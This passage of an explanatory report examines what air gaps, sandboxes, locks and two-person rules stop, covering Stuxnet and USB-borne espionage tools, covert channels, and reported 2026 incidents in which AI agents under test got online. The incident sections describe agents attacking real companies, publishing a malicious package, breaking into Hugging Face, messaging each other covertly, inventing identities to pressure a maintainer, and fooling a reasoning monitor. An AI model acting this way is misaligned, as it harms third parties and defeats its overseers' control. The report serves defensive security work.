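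where each probability assumes that the intruder has got past the barriers before it. With invented numbers, suppose that 1 intruder in 10 reaches the controls, 1 in 20 of those knows how to do damage, and the remaining safeguards fail 1 time in 10. Then 1 intrusion in 2,000 causes damage. If AI doubled the share of intruders who reach the controls, the figure would rise to 1 in 1,000. If AI instead gave half of those who reach the controls the knowledge they need, it would rise to 1 in 200.

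Some equipment takes almost no expertise to misuse, because the manufacturer has packaged a whole process into one command. In October 2026, attackers spoiled fresh food at hundreds of French supermarkets by remotely triggering the defrost function on their refrigeration systems, a normal function that can be used without understanding compressors. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites reports that the attack affected about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores.

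The attacks continued elsewhere in Europe into November and also targeted a blood service's cold storage. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* attributes their success to controllers exposed to the internet and unchanged default passwords. A model that found such controllers faster would directly raise the risk of such attacks, but its knowledge of refrigeration would help an attacker little.

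## What does an air gap stop, and how have air gaps failed?

An air gap stops anyone who needs a network connection to reach a machine. It would have stopped the attackers who spoiled food in French supermarkets, because they reached the refrigeration controllers over the internet. An air gap does not stop files that staff carry in on USB drives, and nearly all publicly known malware designed to cross air gaps has used USB drives to do so. Building such malware takes far more effort than breaking into a connected site, so the groups behind it have mostly been spies with a government's resources.

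### What can cross each barrier

A firewall, which is sometimes mistaken for an air gap, restricts traffic between two networks but leaves them connected. Data can still enter the control network even if the firewall only lets that network start connections. If a control server requests a file from an office archive, the file comes back through the same permitted connection, and an intruder who controls the archive can tamper with the file.

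A segmented network has boundaries like this between several zones, so malware that infects the office has to get through at least one more boundary to reach the pumps. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes how attackers in real intrusions in 2025 moved quickly through undivided networks, while well-designed networks made the same intrusions slower, easier to notice and easier to manage.

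A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so ordinary two-way software needs an extra program on each side to stand in for the missing replies.

| Barrier | What can still enter the control network | What can still leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Traffic the rules allow, including replies | Traffic the rules allow, including replies |
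| Segmented network | The same, but traffic from a distant zone has to pass several boundaries | The same |
| Data diode pointing out | Nothing over that link | Readings, logs and alarms |
| Data diode pointing in | Files and commands | Nothing over that link |
| Air gap | Whatever someone carries in | Whatever someone carries out |

USB drives can also get around the first four barriers if staff use them. For machinery, what gets in matters most, because a harmful command has to get in before it can move anything. A saboteur who already knows the plant only has to get malware in, while a spy also has to get stolen files out.

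### Why staff cross the gap on purpose

Every plant needs some data to cross its air gap. Engineers bring in security patches and new control programs, managers want production figures, and a manufacturer's technician may bring a laptop of diagnostic tools. Running an AI model inside the gap adds to this traffic, because someone has to carry in new versions and may have to carry out data for retraining. Developers who isolate AI models during training and testing also have to move data in and out.

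An infected file can look like one of these routine deliveries. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) explains that viruses and worms spread through industrial networks inside backups, office documents, pirated games and cracked applications. Checking each file before it enters reduces the risk, but the check has to detect malware designed to look harmless.

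### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the standard example of code that crossed an air gap and damaged machinery. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Most researchers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

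The air gap kept the attackers from controlling the plant remotely. They could not log in and look around, as the attacker in Monterrey did, or correct mistakes as they saw the effects. They needed detailed knowledge of the plant in advance and had to build that knowledge into code that could recognise its target and act alone.

USB drives helped carry Stuxnet across the air gap. One version exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, so the code could run as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. *Jumping the air gap*, by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, shows that an earlier version used a Windows feature that offered to run programs from a newly inserted drive. Once inside, Stuxnet could spread over the local network and through the project files that engineers used to program controllers. Who first brought it into the plant is still disputed.

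Stuxnet then changed the programs on the controllers. One version closed valves so that gas pressure rose in the centrifuges, and a later version made the motors run too fast and then too slow. The operators could have stopped the machines, but had no reason to because both versions showed them normal readings during the attack.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. The code also spread to about 100,000 computers elsewhere, but did not affect machinery at other plants because it acted only on equipment that matched its target.

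### Seventeen ways to use a USB drive

Stuxnet travelled in the same way as other malware that attacks air-gapped networks, but its purpose was unusual. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 publicly known malware frameworks for attacking such networks, some of them built 15 years apart. All 17 ran on Windows and used USB drives to move data across the gap. ESET found that all were built for some form of espionage, and at least one could also carry out sabotage.

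Most of the frameworks worked without an accomplice on site. They infected an internet-connected computer and, when someone plugged in a USB drive, used the drive to reach the isolated network. A few used no internet-connected computer, which suggests that someone on site prepared the drive and ran the malware deliberately. About half could only send data out, so the attackers could not give the malware new instructions once it was inside.

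These similarities make some defences effective against most of the known tools. More than three-quarters of them relied on malicious shortcuts or on the Windows feature that runs programs from a new drive. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning every drive before it enters, and blocking programs from running directly off a drive. Removing or disabling the ports is the most reliable, but a plant with no working ports needs another way to bring in patches.

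The review covers only known attacks, and there may well be others. Security companies usually find new malware through reports that their products send back automatically, and isolated computers send none. Several frameworks ran for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew of three only from leaked documents.

### Recent campaigns

GoldenJackal, an espionage group that ESET could not tie to any government, later used the same route in two campaigns. In 2019 it attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, and between May 2022 and March 2024 it used a new set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country. Few groups build two separate toolsets for air-gapped systems within five years.

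ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack shows how a USB drive can replace a network connection:

1. Someone plugs a drive into an infected computer that has internet access, and the malware copies itself onto the drive, probably disguised as a folder.
2. Someone plugs the drive into an isolated computer and opens the false folder, which installs the malware. It saves a description of the computer to the drive.
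3. The drive returns to the connected computer. The malware sends the description to the attackers, who can reply with more programs.
4. The drive goes back to the isolated computer, where the new programs run without anyone clicking on them.

ESET inferred parts of this sequence. It never saw the component that copied the malware onto drives, and based its account on a similar tool the group used later. It also doesn't know how the attackers infected the first computer.

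The attackers could send an instruction only when someone moved the drive. If that happened once a day, sending an instruction and getting a reply could take two days. That is fast enough for stealing documents, but far too slow for adjusting a pump in response to its readings. A saboteur working this way would have to send code that could run the attack by itself, as Stuxnet did.

APT37, a group backed by North Korea, ran the other campaign. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. One tool hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts with the same names, so a victim who opens what seems to be their own document runs the malware instead. Another uses a hidden folder, disguised as the Windows Recycle Bin, to carry commands in and stolen files out.

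Park does not name an isolated network that APT37 breached, so the tools are better evidence of the group's aims than of its success. The component meant to infect the next computer was also an empty file when first installed. Park thinks the attackers fill it in later, by hand or with a command.

Other known targets also suggest espionage. Trend Micro's *Tropic Trooper’s USBferry Targets Air-Gapped Networks* describes attacks on the isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries. IBM's *Hive0154, aka Mustang Panda, drops updated Toneshell backdoor* describes a USB worm that runs only on computers in Thailand. Based on how the worm behaves, IBM suspects that it targets isolated government networks. These campaigns show that skilled groups can cross air gaps, but they provide little evidence about how often anyone could damage machinery that way.

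### Sound, heat and radio signals

Researchers have also shown that data can leave an isolated computer without a removable drive. Malware can send data by varying the processor's workload, which changes the heat that a nearby computer detects, or by making sounds with the speakers or fans. It can also make the computer's circuits give off faint radio signals. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel has demonstrated many of these methods.

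In laboratory tests, heat carried a few bits an hour, sound up to a few hundred bits a second, and radio emissions often up to about 1,000 bits a second. A 256-bit encryption key would take 32 hours at 8 bits an hour, or about a quarter of a second at 1,000 bits a second. A one-megabyte document would take more than two hours even at the faster rate. By comparison, a 32-gigabyte USB drive that someone carries across once a day averages about 3 million bits a second:

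$$\frac{32 \times 10^9 \times 8}{86{,}400} \approx 3 \times 10^6$$

These methods also need malware already on the isolated computer, and usually a receiver close by, so an attacker must first have crossed the gap some other way. In 2021, ESET found alleged cases of real attacks using such signals, but none had been publicly analysed and confirmed. GoldenJackal and APT37 used USB drives too. A secret signal would be hard to notice, so the lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that nobody has used one. But a plant with limited money should control its USB drives before it shields its computers against radio leaks.

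### What Kaspersky's figures measure

Kaspersky reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its products blocked threats from the internet on 7.61% of industrial computers and threats from removable media, such as USB drives, on 0.24%. These figures don't by themselves show that isolation works, or that the internet is about 32 times as dangerous as a USB drive.

The figures don't support that conclusion for air-gapped sites. Kaspersky ICS CERT collects them from computers whose owners have agreed to share data with the company's cloud network, and a computer with no outside connection can't send data there. Kaspersky also explains that a blocked internet threat means the computer was allowed to reach outside services at the time, so the 7.61% counts computers that were not air-gapped. On an isolated computer, the internet figure would be zero and removable media could be the main source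 of threats.

The figures also count blocked malware, not damage. Most of the worms and viruses on removable media were either variants of threats from around 2010 or programs that mine cryptocurrency. Kaspersky often can't tell where a threat came from. It blocked malware on 19.15% of the computers, but the shares for the four main sources add up to only 10.71%, so at least 44% of the affected computers had no threat that it traced to any of those sources.

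The data are more useful for showing where staff still rely on USB drives. IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026) reports that electric power ranked first among industries for threats from removable media in the third quarter. A rise in infections in East Asia that quarter apparently began when people opened infected files already stored on their computers, and an air gap would not have removed those files.

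### What isolation costs

Slow patching is the drawback of air gaps that AI affects most. Someone has to test each patch, carry it across the gap and install it, perhaps during a planned shutdown. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw the patch fixes. AI models are speeding up this kind of work, which shortens the time between a patch's release and a working attack.

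A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a plant installs patches every $T$ days, manufacturers release them at random times in between, and attackers need $e$ days after a release to build an attack. As long as $e$ is no larger than $T$, the average time a flaw stays open to attack is

$$\frac{(T-e)^2}{2T}$$

In an example with invented numbers, an isolated plant patches every 90 days and a connected plant every 30. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a new flaw, the isolated plant is exposed for an average of 20 days per flaw and the connected plant is not exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the averages rise to 44 and 14 days. The isolated plant is then exposed about three times as long per flaw, so the air gap is worthwhile only if it cuts the rate of attacks reaching the plant by more than a factor of three.

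For most plants it probably does, since an attack needs working code and something to carry it across the gap. But the calculation leaves out flaws that have no patch, which the gap helps protect against even though faster patching can't. It also leaves out the risk from patches, since patching more often means carrying more files across the gap.

Isolation also makes a plant harder to monitor. The SANS Institute reports that many of the incidents Dragos studied were discovered only after they had disrupted operations, because the organisations lacked the data to detect them. Sites without air gaps have this problem too, but a gap makes it worse because outside analysts can't see the network live. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* suggests that a diode that only lets data out can restore most of that view. OPSWAT sells data diodes, but its argument is sound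 for a plant where the main concern is commands coming in. The plant would no longer be strictly air-gapped, and secrets could leave through the diode.

Staff may also undo an air gap because it is inconvenient. A technician who is tired of driving to a remote pumping station at night might install a mobile modem and never record it. A manufacturer might leave a remote link in place after a repair, or supply a controller whose built-in AI needs a cloud connection. An undocumented link can be worse than an official one because it may have no firewall and nobody monitors it. Owners who rely on an air gap need to search regularly for such links, including wireless ones, instead of trusting the network diagram.

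### Are air gaps a myth?

Some security writers think air gaps are outdated. Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity to OT* calls traditional isolation "no longer realistic" because companies connect their systems to raise productivity. OPSWAT writes that the air-gap assumption no longer holds.

This is true of many plants. Kaspersky found that at least 7.61% of the industrial computers it monitored could reach outside services in a single quarter, and the true share is probably much higher. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes another group that targets industrial control systems exposed to the internet. These cases show that many plants lack an air gap, but they don't show that a real one is useless.

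An air gap makes attacks harder, so fewer people can carry them out. ESET concludes that breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one, and that only advanced groups had built frameworks for doing so. Its review found 17 such frameworks. In one quarter of 2026, Kaspersky blocked malware from 10,904 families on industrial computers. The two counts measure different things, but they suggest that very little malware is designed to cross an air gap and keep communicating with its makers.

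AI could weaken this advantage by making the code easier to write. A group that could not have built GoldenJackal's tools in 2019 might now build something similar with a coding model's help. The attackers would still need someone to carry the drive, and to sabotage a plant they would still need to understand its processes without being able to explore it over a network.

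## Can an AI system be kept off the internet?

A developer can probably keep a model off the internet during training and testing, but only if it uses several barriers and checks often that they work. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic got online during tests that their developers thought were offline. Few developers try to keep a model offline permanently, because many customers want it to use the internet.

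### The boxing argument

Writers on AI risk have long discussed *boxing*, which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a channel its makers control. They usually pictured a computer with no network connection and a single text terminal. The person at the terminal was the obvious weak point, because the AI might talk them into letting it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, used role-play games, starting in 2002, to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI, and a volunteer who expected to resist any argument played the gatekeeper. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by refusing. By Yudkowsky's account, the gatekeeper released the AI in three of five games.

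These games are weak evidence because there were only five, the transcripts are secret, and opening an imaginary box harms nobody. They do suggest that people are poor judges of how well they would resist persuasion. An AI might also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, since recent models have out-argued champion debaters.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the *oracle*, an AI that acts only by answering questions. They considered physically isolating it, limiting its output and resetting it between questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous.

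An AI that sends nothing out can't do much harm, but it is useless. Once an AI gives answers that people act on, it affects the world through those people, as the advisory model does at the hypothetical water plant.

One reply is to limit the system's output to a few short answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry only one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible messages, which is too little to convey a persuasive speech or a working program. But a single wrong "yes" can still do damage if the question was whether a valve is safe to open.

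Another reply is to ask only for answers that people can check without trusting the AI. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. But most of what people want from AI is harder to check. Nobody has an equally reliable test for a new drug or a large piece of software.

A more modest reply is that the box only has to hold until the developer knows whether to trust the model. This is closest to what AI companies now do, since they sell models that browse the web and run programs but try to confine new ones during training and testing. The practical question is now whether a boundary can hold for a few months against a model trained to solve hard problems.

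### Sandboxes and air gaps for AI

When a model acts as an agent, the software that carries out its requests usually runs inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. A virtual computer is a program that behaves like a separate machine but may share hardware with many others.

A sandbox with no internet access is still connected to other systems. It exchanges text with the servers that run the model, and it may need other services, such as one that supplies software packages. If one of those services can reach the internet, the model may be able to get online by exploiting a flaw in that service.

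An air gap would put the model, the sandbox and every supporting service on dedicated hardware with no outside connection. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security executives at Accenture and Todyl called for this after OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox in July. Both companies sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the recommendation. But the executives are right that an air gap is a much stronger barrier, and none of the tests that went wrong in 2026 had one.

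### How models got online in 2026

Between July and September, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. The causes differed, as did the time it took anyone to understand what was happening.

| Cause | Whose test | What was meant to keep the model offline | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured isolation | Anthropic, with an outside testing firm | Network settings that were wrong | Up to about seven months |
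| Software boundary that failed | OpenAI | Sandboxes and restricted services | About eight weeks |
| Deliberate access | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Nothing | Three days |

All of these cases involved cybersecurity tests, in which the task was to break into something. The models also ran with some or all of their usual safeguards against hacking switched off, so testers could measure their full ability. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would attack a real system in ordinary use.

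### Misconfigured isolation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents the company found by searching 141,006 past test runs. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests in which they occurred. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

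In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained passwords and access to a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into a real company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

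These incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That sounds rare, but developers run so many tests that rare failures add up. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of only 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure in 141,006 runs would be about 76%.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

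Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task.

The September explanation is better supported than the July one, which relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. For the September explanation, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

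Telling a model that it has no internet access does not prevent it from getting online. A false statement can make matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making a claim about the environment. It also asks them to verify that the model is isolated before every evaluation.

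Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. That seems right, because in each case the model got online through a connection that was already open.

### A software boundary that failed

In May and June, OpenAI was training new research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Many of the training environments had no internet access, but their sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. Agents exploited flaws in that service to get online and to leave messages for one another.

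In July, agents taking a difficult hacking test used this access to look for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

One OpenAI team saw the first warning, unauthorized messages and internet use, in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt and restarted the tests. The rebuild closed particular routes to the internet, but sandboxes could still reach a service with its own connection, and agents were online again by July 8. A security alert on July 19 led investigators to the rest of the activity.

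The agents' messages also show which tasks they were stuck on. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the Hugging Face incident came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Part of this difference may arise because agents spend longer on harder tasks. But Anthropic also found that agents look for other routes when a task can't be completed, and it now asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution. This takes much less work than rebuilding a network, and it makes agents less likely to look for a way past whatever boundary is in place.

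### Deliberate internet access

AISI, the government body that runs the "Cooling Tower" attack simulation, deliberately gave its agents internet access to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

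Nine of the 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which attempted 43, and the other came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted 35. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. This resembled Yudkowsky's game, except that the maintainer was a real gatekeeper and had not agreed to take part. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

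No agent broke out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems, or tried to. The sandbox protected AISI but not people on the internet, because AISI had left the internet connection open. Some prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring caught the unusual traffic, and nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. AISI is now adding live monitoring and requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

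### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI strengthened its boundaries after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes network controls designed so that a single compromised program or service could not by itself open a path to the internet. But on September 20, a research model got online during a training run.

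The cause was a misconfigured server, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI stopped its most advanced training until October 1. The company had just spent weeks strengthening its defences but still made the same general kind of mistake as Anthropic and Irregular, which suggests that careful design is not enough without regular checks of the actual settings.

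OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company's most advanced models now train on a stored copy of the web. When a model searches or opens a page, a server inside the boundary supplies the saved version. The model can still learn to find and read information, but its request never reaches the real website, so it can't log in, post a message or attack anything there.

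OpenAI also places several boundaries between a model and the internet. A sandbox limits what a program can do on its machine, and separate network controls limit what that machine can connect to. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox should still be on a network with no route to the internet. This works only if no single flaw or wrong setting can open every layer.

OpenAI looked for such flaws by having teams of its strongest models attack the boundaries, using hundreds of billions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The models still found ways through. OpenAI sent out fixes and added monitoring, but it expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about yet.

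The last major addition is a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every research job that runs a model, which can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. This is a sensible safe state because halting a research model delays work and costs money but, unlike halting a chlorine pump, does not leave people without clean water.

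The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the job unless they could establish within up to 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. On that schedule, a halt could take about an hour, of which the switch would take roughly 1%.

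An agent can do a lot in an hour, so delays in stopping it matter. OpenAI has since automated its response to the most urgent case, in which a model in training reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The job now stops without waiting for a human decision, but only if monitoring detects the access.

### Why this is not an air gap

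Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet isolate its models completely, because tests need some outside connections to run and to let people monitor them. Anthropic cut live internet access from its internal evaluations on October 9, but its rules for outside testers include a similar exception. The testers' sandboxes should have no internet access by default, but may connect to the model's *API*, the interface through which programs send it text and receive replies.

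An outside tester needs that link because the sandbox and the model are in different places. The tester could remove it by running a copy of the model on site, but the developer would then have to hand over the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and trust the tester's locks and guards to prevent theft. Keeping the link is probably safer in most cases, as long as it carries only the model's text and the results of its actions.

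Remote monitoring creates another link. A data diode that only lets data out could send logs to staff elsewhere, but those staff couldn't send a stop command back through it. Halting the model would require someone on site or an automatic system inside the air gap. Anything the model managed to write into the logs would also leave through the diode.

### What a full air gap would cost

Keeping an AI system off the internet would first harm its training. A stored copy of the web goes out of date, and a model can't use it to practise tasks that depend on a live site's response, such as booking a ticket. OpenAI's offline training already has these drawbacks. With an air gap, staff would also have to carry in every update and dataset by hand, as they do at isolated plants.

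Monitoring would also need more hardware inside the air gap. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a developer ran a model on 10,000 chips, it might need about 2,000 more of the same kind for the monitors. A developer whose systems are online needs that capacity too, but can put it in another building or borrow it from other work.

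In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its sandboxes and networks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Moving everything behind an air gap would probably take longer than these changes did.

Offline tests also reveal less. Because an agent could contact a real software maintainer, AISI learned that the agent would invent people to deceive one. A realistic simulation might have shown this too, but Anthropic found it hard to tell how well its simulated results carry over to the real world. A developer that tested only offline might first see such behaviour after release. Anthropic therefore still allows some tests to use the internet, if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope.

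The case for an air gap is strongest for hacking tests on new models. These tests are short, need relatively little outside data, and produced the most serious incidents of 2026. The case is weaker for training as a whole, which lasts much longer and depends on many more people and services.

### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap would not stop people from acting on what a model writes. Developers train models to use their output, so some of it has to leave the isolated system. If an engineer copies a program that the model wrote onto a connected computer and runs it, the program can do whatever that computer allows.

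Developers can use another AI to check the output, but that AI may be persuaded too. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. One type, which reviews a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

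Releasing a model ends its isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* prescribes sandboxes for models in research. The company relies on alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and on protections against misuse and misalignment once customers do. Customers can connect their copies to the web at any time, and those copies keep any harmful tendency that testing missed.

The model's behavior then matters more than where the developer trained it. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Public models also have filters that the test models lacked. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

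## What do locks, guards and two-person rules add?

Locks, guards and two-person rules protect a computer from people who try to tamper with it in person, which network isolation can't do. An intruder or insider could carry off a disk that holds a model's weights, plug in an infected USB drive or disable a safety device. These controls also determine who can reach the power switch if someone needs to stop an AI system quickly.

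### What someone in the room can do

RAND (2024) drew on published cases and interviews with more than 30 experts to list 38 ways of stealing a model's weights. Seven involve physical access, ranging from leaving infected USB drives around an office to a military takeover.

The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, which protects them from slow leaks but not from physical theft. At 1,000 bits a second, a typical upper speed for radio leaks from an isolated computer, one terabyte would take about 250 years to send, but it fits on a pocket-sized drive. Encrypting the weights helps, but an encryption key is short enough to leak by radio, so a thief could carry out the encrypted file and unlock it with the leaked key.

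An intruder can also do damage without taking anything. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that provides remote control and communications. Plugging one into an isolated computer could end its air gap. At a London branch of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as night cleaners installed devices that recorded what staff typed.

Searching visitors and banning personal devices make both attacks harder, but they don't help if guards let in equipment that has already been compromised. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation.

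### Insiders

Locks and guards also don't stop an attacker who has permission to enter. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the attackers behind Stuxnet set up front companies to get one mechanic into Natanz with a USB drive. If that account is right, the guards at Natanz admitted someone who was helping the attackers.

Nuclear plants have some of the strictest access controls in industry, and insiders are their main security problem. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017), insiders carried out or helped with nearly all nuclear thefts and sabotage whose circumstances are known. In 2014, someone at the Doel-4 plant in Belgium drained the turbine's lubricant, which shut the plant for months. Insiders probably account for a smaller share of incidents at sites that outsiders can enter more easily.

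Insiders can also weaken a safeguard long before anyone needs it. A paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes suspected tampering at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, where staff found engine coolant in the oil of a backup diesel generator. The generator would have failed if the plant had lost outside power.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some techniques for building better AI. Bag searches don't prevent such leaks, because employees can remember what they saw or heard.

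### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive action. The best-known version protects nuclear weapons. In US missile silos, two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule for sensitive information after Edward Snowden's leaks, when it had at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013).

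An invented example shows how much the rule could help. Suppose each of 1,000 administrators has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal a model's weights in a given year. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one theft is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Now suppose the company assigns them at random to 500 fixed pairs, and each person's honesty is independent of their partner's. Both members of a given pair are dishonest one time in a million, so the chance of a theft falls to about

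$$500 \times 0.001^2 = 0.05\%$$

This is more than a thousandfold improvement, but nearly all of it depends on independence.

| What the second person does | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| No second person needed | 63% |
| Assigned at random, and independent | 0.05% |
| Gives in to persuasion or a bribe 1 time in 10 | 10% |
| Chosen by the thief, who can find any other thief on the staff | 26% |
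| Approves 95% of requests without reading them | 61% |

Routine approval weakens a two-person rule the most, even when the second person is honest. A tired colleague who has approved a thousand harmless requests is likely to approve the next one. A company can measure this by occasionally submitting fake harmful requests and recording how often they are refused.

Reducing the number of people with access also helps, and it doesn't depend on a second person's attention. With 20 administrators instead of 1,000, the chance of a theft would be about 2% even if each could act alone. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

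Two-person rules may also be vulnerable to threats of violence. *The Other Insiders* (Applegate, 2014) suggests that people may give in more easily when they hold only part of a code, because their own part seems less important. In the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, robbers coerced two keyholders by threatening their families. One robbery can't show whether sharing control made coercion easier, since a single keyholder might have given in just as quickly.

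Physical presence matters when a two-person rule is applied to AI agents. An agent can invent people online to press for approval, as one did in AISI's tests, but it can't turn a second key in a locked room. Two copies of one model shouldn't count as two people, since they tend to share mistakes.

### RAND's security levels

RAND grouped defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures below it.

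| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of physical measures | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre | – |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guards, a log of visitors | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | A log of all access, no devices near the weights | 4 |
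| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, routine device inspections | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. One obstacle is that isolation is hard to maintain. An expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

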